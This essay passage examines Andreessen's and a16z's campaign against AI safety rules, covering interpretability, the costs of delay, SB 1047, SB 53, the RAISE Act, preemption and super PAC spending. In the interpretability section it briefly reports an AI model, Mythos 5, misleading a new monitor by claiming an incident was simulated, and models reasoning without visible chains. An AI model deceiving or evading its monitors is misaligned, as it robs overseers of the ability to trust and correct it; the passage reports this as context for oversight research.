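Much of this dispute would end if engineers could look inside a model and identify its aims. In 2023 Andreessen's firm, a16z, submitted *written evidence on Large Language Models* to an inquiry by the UK House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee. The firm noted that safety advocates often call AI models a "black box" whose reasoning nobody can follow, but asserted that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured "the integrity of open-source code models".

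The claim was false. Researchers at the leading laboratories who study the question flatly rejected it, according to *Do experts understand what's going on inside AIs?*, an online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book. The firm had put the same sentence in a letter to President Biden, which Andreessen, Horowitz and several prominent engineers signed. One of the engineers, John Carmack, later said he had not proofread the letter. He and Martin Casado, an a16z partner, conceded the sentence was wrong.

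The mistake mattered because a16z was using it to defend open-weight models. Anyone can read the billions of numbers in such a model, but reading them doesn't reveal what the model will do next. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later wrote that people outside the field are right to be alarmed that "we do not understand how our own AI creations work". He was hopeful that researchers would develop something like an MRI scanner for AI.

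That hope has shrunk. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, once aimed to explain completely how a model works. Google DeepMind's team gave up that aim to work on narrower practical problems (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). A year later, Anthropic's team reported a similar shift, towards work that can help with safety within about 18 months (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). Its tools can translate some of a model's internal activity into text, and Anthropic already uses monitors built on them, but they are not yet reliable enough to be a main line of defence.

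Developers have also relied on an easier method, reading the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts, but this is becoming less effective. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so there is less to read. What a model does write can also mislead. When Anthropic tested a new monitor on the PyPI incident, Mythos 5's claims that everything was simulated convinced the monitor too. Looking inside the model gave only weak evidence that its statements differed from its internal state.

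The phrase "black box" can exaggerate how little engineers understand about AI systems. Tech Policy Press published a critique of the phrase as partly industry myth-making, on the grounds that engineers understand how these systems work in general even though they cannot control each internal connection. That is fair, but Anthropic could not have used that general understanding to predict what Mythos 5 was about to do.

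### Cults and salaries

Andreessen's charges that the AI safety field is a cult and that people in it are paid to raise alarm have some basis. Much of the field's early money came from a small circle of donors, and many of its people knew one another socially.

But the fear is common far outside that circle. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, most of them academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Worried researchers may have been more likely to reply, and people who build a technology can be poor judges of its effects, as Andreessen says of nuclear physicists. Even so, "cult" is a poor description of a concern shared by much of the profession.

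Alexander adds that the company leaders who now warn about AI gave the same warnings before they had companies. Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team in August 2026, says competition pushes every leading company to underinvest in safety. He moved to METR, so he is still paid to work on AI risk, but no longer by a company that sells AI.

One could just as easily make the same charge against Andreessen, whose firm has invested heavily in AI. Alexander's defence applies to him too, because he was enthusiastic about technology long before he had AI investments to protect. And Point Nine, which also makes its money from startups, came to the opposite view of the danger.

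Heart disease is real even though cardiologists earn money from treating it, and an argument about machines and goals is likewise no better or worse because of who pays for it. Motives matter more when outsiders have to take someone's word. Anthropic published the Mythos 5 transcript, so anyone can check its interpretation of that incident, but much of the evidence behind its risk report is private. An investor's confidence that nothing will go wrong should be checked just as carefully.

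### What a year's delay would cost

Andreessen wrote that AI "can save lives — if we let it" (quoted in Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause*, 2023). If so, delaying AI means some people die whom it could have saved, and one can work out how much a delay would have to improve safety to justify those deaths.

Suppose AI would prevent 6 million deaths a year, roughly a tenth of all deaths. A one-year delay would then result in 6 million more deaths. Extinction would kill the 8.2 billion people now alive. The delay would therefore prevent as many expected deaths as it causes if it lowered the chance of extinction by 6 million divided by 8.2 billion, or about 0.07 percentage points.

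The larger the danger, the smaller the share of it a one-year delay has to remove to be worth it. Franzen (2026) reports in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, puts the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%. At 10%, removing less than one hundredth of the danger would be enough. At 1%, the delay would have to remove about 7% of it, and at 0.1%, nearly three quarters. If the danger is below 0.07%, as Andreessen thinks, no one-year delay could be worth it.

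Andreessen's side can dispute whether a pause would help, as well as the size of the danger. A pause helps only if researchers learn something useful during it and China does not catch up. Delays also tend to last. Andreessen could point to nuclear power, where caution in the 1970s held back construction for decades. At the same rate, a twenty-year delay would result in 120 million deaths, and the break-even point would rise to about 1.5 percentage points.

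Those who want a delay reply that this calculation overstates the harm a delay would do. A pause on the most powerful general models could still let researchers use existing ones to search for drugs. *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) discusses Andreessen's own view that many of the biggest barriers to progress are institutional, such as regulation and infrastructure. That view gives another reason to doubt the calculation, because if hospitals and regulators are what hold up a treatment, a year without a stronger model may delay it by much less than a year.

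The sum also leaves out everyone not yet born. Including them would make extinction far worse and the break-even point far lower, though philosophers disagree about how much weight to give people who may never exist.

### Building the defences first

Buterin would avoid some of this trade-off by speeding up technologies that protect against attack more than those that help attackers. He calls this d/acc, in which "acc" stands for acceleration and the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralized or differential. His examples include vaccines, cleaner indoor air and software that programmers can prove free of certain flaws. He doesn't expect the pursuit of profit alone to produce enough of these protective technologies.

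Andreessen also wants defenders to have AI, so the two men hold similar views on misuse. Franzen, who does not expect extinction, likewise worries most about people using AI to hurt and oppress others. The disagreement is about whether defence will keep up if everything accelerates at once. It may in computing, because the same AI that finds a flaw can help repair it. In biology, an attacker has an advantage because a new virus can spread worldwide in weeks, while a vaccine takes months to test and manufacture.

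Buterin also distrusts the doomers' remedies. Unchained quotes his complaint that both camps have too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". Either a licensing board or the companies that win an unrestricted race could become such a group.

Buterin has since accepted that defence may not be enough. In January 2025 he restated his case in *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) and suggested making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm. If that proved too weak, he wanted governments to be able to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two in an emergency, to gain time. That would require the kind of worldwide control over computers that Andreessen considers worse than the danger from AI.

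## The campaign against AI safety laws

A few months before Buterin proposed making AI developers liable for harm, California nearly did so. In February 2024 Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, a bill meant to prevent catastrophes involving the largest AI models. a16z helped defeat it, and has since fought similar laws in other states, in Congress and in elections.

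### California's SB 1047

In its final form, the bill covered a model only if training it took more than 10^26 arithmetic operations and cost more than $100 million. As far as outsiders could tell, no model then on the market exceeded both thresholds. A company that did a large amount of further training on a covered model, and spent more than $10 million on it, would have become responsible for the new version.

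Before training, a developer had to protect the model against theft, make sure it could shut the model down, and write a safety plan. Before release, it had to assess whether the model could cause or enable "critical harm", such as mass deaths from a biological weapon or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. The developer could not release the model if an unreasonable risk remained. Outside auditors had to check its compliance every year, and it had to report any safety incident to the state's attorney general within 72 hours.

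The liability rules were narrower than many opponents implied. Developers owed "reasonable care", the usual standard in negligence law, so a company that took sensible precautions would not be at fault merely because a criminal misused its model. The attorney general could seek penalties when a violation had caused death, injury or damage to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, rising to 30% for later violations. For a model that took $100 million of computing power to train, the maximum was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

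a16z argued that the bill would hurt startups anyway. Hardly any startup spends $100 million on training a model, but many build products on open-weight models that larger companies give away. A company that publishes its weights can't recall them or see what people do with them. If it could be liable for a stranger's cheap modification, its lawyers might advise it to stop publishing, and the startups would lose their raw material. This was a16z's best argument. Wiener met it partway. He limited the shutdown duty to copies that the developer still controlled, and the $10 million rule moved responsibility for expensive modifications to whoever made them. Cheap modifications remained the original developer's problem, and removing a model's safety training is usually cheap.

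The firm also objected that the bill regulated a technology instead of its uses. Like Andreessen in 2023, it favored enforcing existing laws against people who misuse AI. But only the developer can test a model before release, and a law that applies only to users does not require the developer to do so.

To stop the bill, a16z hired a lobbying firm with close ties to Governor Gavin Newsom, wrote to Wiener, and used its podcasts to urge founders to object. Opponents also warned that developers could go to jail for failing to foresee how someone would misuse their software. Wiener answered a16z and the startup incubator Y Combinator in an open letter that July. He pointed out that the criminal risk came from a requirement to certify compliance under penalty of perjury, so a developer would commit a crime only by deliberately lying to the state. The jail warning was misleading, though it had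 a basis in the bill's text, and the legislature removed the perjury clause in August.

The bill passed at the end of August, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He wrote that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill took no account of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, which resembled a16z's case for regulating uses. But a16z feared that the law would cover too many small developers, while Newsom's first objection was that it would miss them.

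### Little Tech and the turn to Trump

While the bill was before the legislature, a16z turned its objections into a general rule for deciding which politicians to support. In the "Little Tech Agenda" of July 2024, Andreessen and Horowitz promised that, "regardless of party and regardless of their positions on other issues", they would support politicians who helped startups, oppose those who did not, and work in good faith with the undecided. They also blamed regulatory capture for slow productivity growth.

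Less than two weeks later they endorsed Trump. Andreessen explained the decision in December 2024, when he told the journalist Bari Weiss that meetings with Biden officials that May had been "absolutely horrifying". He said the officials told him not to fund AI startups, because the government would let only two or three large companies develop AI, under its close control. He said they also told him that the government had classified whole areas of physics during the Cold War. Former Biden officials denied that anyone had described such a plan.

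The public record fits the denial better. Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers of the largest models to report their safety tests to the government but did not require anyone to get a licence. In July 2024 his Commerce Department advised against restricting open-weight models. Officials may have been blunter in private, but Horowitz gave a milder account much closer to the time. In a July 2024 podcast quoted in Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* (2026), he complained that the White House thought "only a few companies will be able to field big models", a prediction about cost that Andreessen may have heard as a threat.

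In the same podcast, Horowitz compared safety rules for future AI to outlawing cars because someone might one day build one that went 500 miles an hour. He preferred the view Trump had given them over a three-hour dinner at his New Jersey golf club, that AI is "very scary, but we absolutely have to win" against China. The Republican platform promised to repeal Biden's order, and Trump did so on his first day back in office. Mike Masnick, who wrote the Techdirt article, thinks policy was never the real reason for the endorsement. He argues that Andreessen and Horowitz backed Trump because he would meet with them and let them write the rules. But they did get much of the policy they had asked for, so the endorsement also fits their own single-issue rule.

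### The fight over state laws

With a friendly president in office, a16z pressed for federal preemption, in which national law overrides state AI laws. It argues that a large company can afford lawyers in 50 states and a startup can't. That is a real cost, particularly where states define the same thing differently. But there is no general federal AI safety law to replace the state laws.

The first attempt at federal preemption would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from Trump's budget bill. By November Republican leaders were looking for another way to pass preemption, according to Quinlan's *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (2025). They failed again, and on 11 December Trump signed an executive order instead. In it, he directed the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws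 in court and threatened to withhold some broadband money from states that kept laws the administration considered burdensome. A president can't repeal a state law by order, and six months later states were regulating AI more than before, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

By then California and New York, the two states that mattered most, had enacted AI safety laws. Newsom signed SB 53, Wiener's replacement for SB 1047, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents, and it protects whistleblowers. Its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. It requires no outside audits and does not forbid the release of a dangerous model. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in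 December 2025 after narrowing it to resemble SB 53. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and takes effect on 1 January 2027.

a16z disliked SB 53 too. Its head of government affairs, Collin McCune, acknowledged that the law took some account of startups but objected that it still regulated how companies develop AI. In December 2025 the firm published its own plan for a federal law. It would punish harmful uses of AI, protect children and require developers to publish basic facts about their models. States could still enforce ordinary laws against fraud and other harms, but only Congress could regulate the development of models.

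Since then Congress has moved towards combining preemption with stricter federal rules. In June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed overriding state laws for three years, and a safety group complained that their draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). A Senate draft in September would also override state laws, but it would impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). SB 53 does not give California the power to block models. Neither draft had become law by early December 2026. If something like the Senate version passes, a16z will get the preemption it wanted, but through a federal law stronger than any of the state laws it overrides.

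### Leading the Future

The firm also pursued preemption by trying to change who sits in Congress. In August 2025 it helped launch Leading the Future, a super PAC that supports candidates who favour light regulation and a single national rulebook. In July 2026 Stan wrote in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* that such groups aim to block state AI rules and punish the lawmakers who push them.

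Published figures for the super PAC's money differ because they count different things. The $100 million announced at its launch was the total committed, some of which it had not yet received. Andreessen and Horowitz have given $25 million each, according to filings described in Stan (2026), *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna are also among the largest donors. Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* reports that the super PAC held $31.5 million at the end of June, just after sending $10 million each to two affiliates, Think Big and American Mission. Counting that $20 million as both the parent's money and the affiliates' overstates the network's funds.

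Leading the Future's main target was Alex Bores, a New York assemblyman who had co-written the RAISE Act and was running for Congress in Manhattan. It spent more than $8.1 million against him in the Democratic primary that June. Public First, a rival network with large donations from Anthropic, spent about $15 million supporting him, but he lost to Micah Lasher. Lasher had also campaigned on AI safety, so Bores's defeat did not gain the campaign a vote against AI regulation in Congress. The result may still frighten other legislators, since few of them could count on $15 million in outside support.

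By late October, voters in both parties had turned against the AI industry enough that its super PACs were changing tactics, according to Sledge (2026), *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*. Leading the Future spent about $10 million in the general election, mostly on safe seats. Two super PACs linked to it spent $4.8 million supporting Republican Darline Graham in the South Carolina Senate race, the most the industry spent on a competitive seat. She lost to Annie Andrews, a Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline". The network ended the campaign with just over $20 million. OpenAI's Sam Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

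Critics sometimes make the defeat sound larger by adding cryptocurrency's losses to AI's. White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) reports that the side backed by either industry lost nine of the first 12 competitive races called. But crypto supplied about $170 million of that $250 million, including $64 million for a failed attempt to keep the Democrat Sherrod Brown out of the Senate. AI super PACs on both sides of the safety debate spent only $79 million. Stan also notes that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost, so Graham's defeat may have had more to do with her party than with AI.

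The industry's own scorecards are no more reliable. In *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, White (2026) explains that a super PAC can inflate its success rate by giving small sums to candidates who are certain to win. Crypto's main super PAC won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future prefers safe seats, so its success rate may be inflated too, although money given to a safe winner can still buy goodwill.

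### Do the big companies want the rules?

Andreessen's theory of Baptists and bootleggers predicts that large AI companies will back safety laws. Their positions on the three main state laws give the theory limited support.

| Law | Large companies against | Large companies in favour |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | OpenAI, Google, Meta | Elon Musk, who owns xAI; Anthropic said after amendments that the benefits probably outweighed the costs |
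| SB 53 (2025) | OpenAI and Meta lobbied against it | Anthropic |
| RAISE Act (2025) | Trade groups that represent Google and Meta | OpenAI and Anthropic, once the governor had narrowed it |

SB 1047 was the strictest of the three and would have imposed the most paperwork, so the theory predicts that it would have attracted the most bootleggers. Instead, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, as a16z did. OpenAI's opposition is especially hard to reconcile with the theory because Altman had asked the Senate for AI licensing a year earlier. Perhaps he supported rules only while they were hypothetical, or wanted them to be federal.

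A defender of the theory can point out that large companies later accepted SB 53 and the RAISE Act, once these required little more than the companies already did. A company that has a safety department loses nothing when the law requires one. The libertarian magazine Reason called the new rules self-serving in the title of *The age of stupid—and self-serving—AI regulation is here!* (2026). But both laws exempt small companies from their main duties, which a law written to keep out startups would hardly do. The theory would be stronger if legislators later lowered the $500 million threshold and the large companies approved.

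The calls AI chiefs made in 2026 for a slowdown fit it better. Antitrust law forbids rivals from agreeing to produce less, because doing so lets them charge more and protect their lead. The Associated Press reported that chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI on 18 September, alleging that their leaders' public support for slowing down amounted to such an agreement. Anthropic's Dario Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, whereas Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. Companies running a cartel would be unlikely to ask for permission in public. A slowdown would also reduce the companies' sales and give outsiders, including Meta and Chinese laboratories, time to catch up. The lawsuit has not established that the companies colluded, though it does show why the proposal needs independent supervision.

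Large companies can also profit from having no rules, and some of them fund the campaign against regulation. Brockman, the president of OpenAI, is among the main funders of a cause that a16z presents as a defence of startups. Masnick says the Little Tech agenda "always rang hollow" because Andreessen sits on the board of Meta, which Masnick considers the company most hostile to small rivals. The board seat doesn't prove bad faith, since Meta and startups both gained from weak limits on open-weight models, but it does give Andreessen a duty to one of the incumbents he warns against. A clearer example of regulatory capture than SB 53 came in May 2026, when Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, helped persuade Trump not to sign an order that would have set up government testing of advanced models, according to Kahn (2026), *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*.

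### China and the order of June 2026

Andreessen and his allies most often answer the case for safety laws by pointing to China. American rules that slow American companies more than China's rules slow Chinese ones could bring about the Chinese dominance Andreessen fears most. The argument is strongest for open-weight models. Startups will use whichever free model is best, and Martin Casado of a16z said in 2025 that most of the startups he saw using open models had chosen Chinese ones. A law that made Meta or another American company stop publishing its weights would leave that market to China.

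The argument applies much less to the laws that passed. Publishing a safety plan and reporting accidents costs a company with $500 million in revenue very little, and neither requirement reduces its supply of chips or engineers. China also requires many of its own companies to submit chatbots for a security assessment before releasing them to the public. And if researchers do not yet know how to control very capable AI, building it first might not be a victory.

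His administration has since acted on both. On 2 June 2026 Trump signed a weaker version of the order he had pulled in May. It creates a voluntary framework for developers to give the government access to certain frontier models 30 days before deployment, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. One clause rules out "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting". The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights argued in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) that the order nevertheless builds much of what a mandatory system would need.

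The government soon went further than the order. Citing national security, it told Anthropic to suspend foreign access to Claude Fable 5 and another model, and Anthropic turned off Fable 5 and Mythos 5. It also made OpenAI limit the release of GPT-5.6, and officials were angry that Meta would not let them examine its models in advance. Masnick called this "a much dumber and much worse version" of what Andreessen and Horowitz had accused Biden of planning, and said there were now only "crickets" from the two men.

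Andreessen did post an ironic tribute to AI regulation in June, praising the order, safety and large new compliance industry it would bring, and suggesting that the same kind of regulators would once have banned horse-drawn carriages. People disagreed about what he meant. Coinlive, a cryptocurrency news site, relayed a report that the post reached no single conclusion and emphasized a lasting conflict between safety and the freedom to innovate. The mockery matches what he has written about regulation since 2023, but it is much gentler than his comments about Biden, even though Biden's officials never made a company switch off a model.
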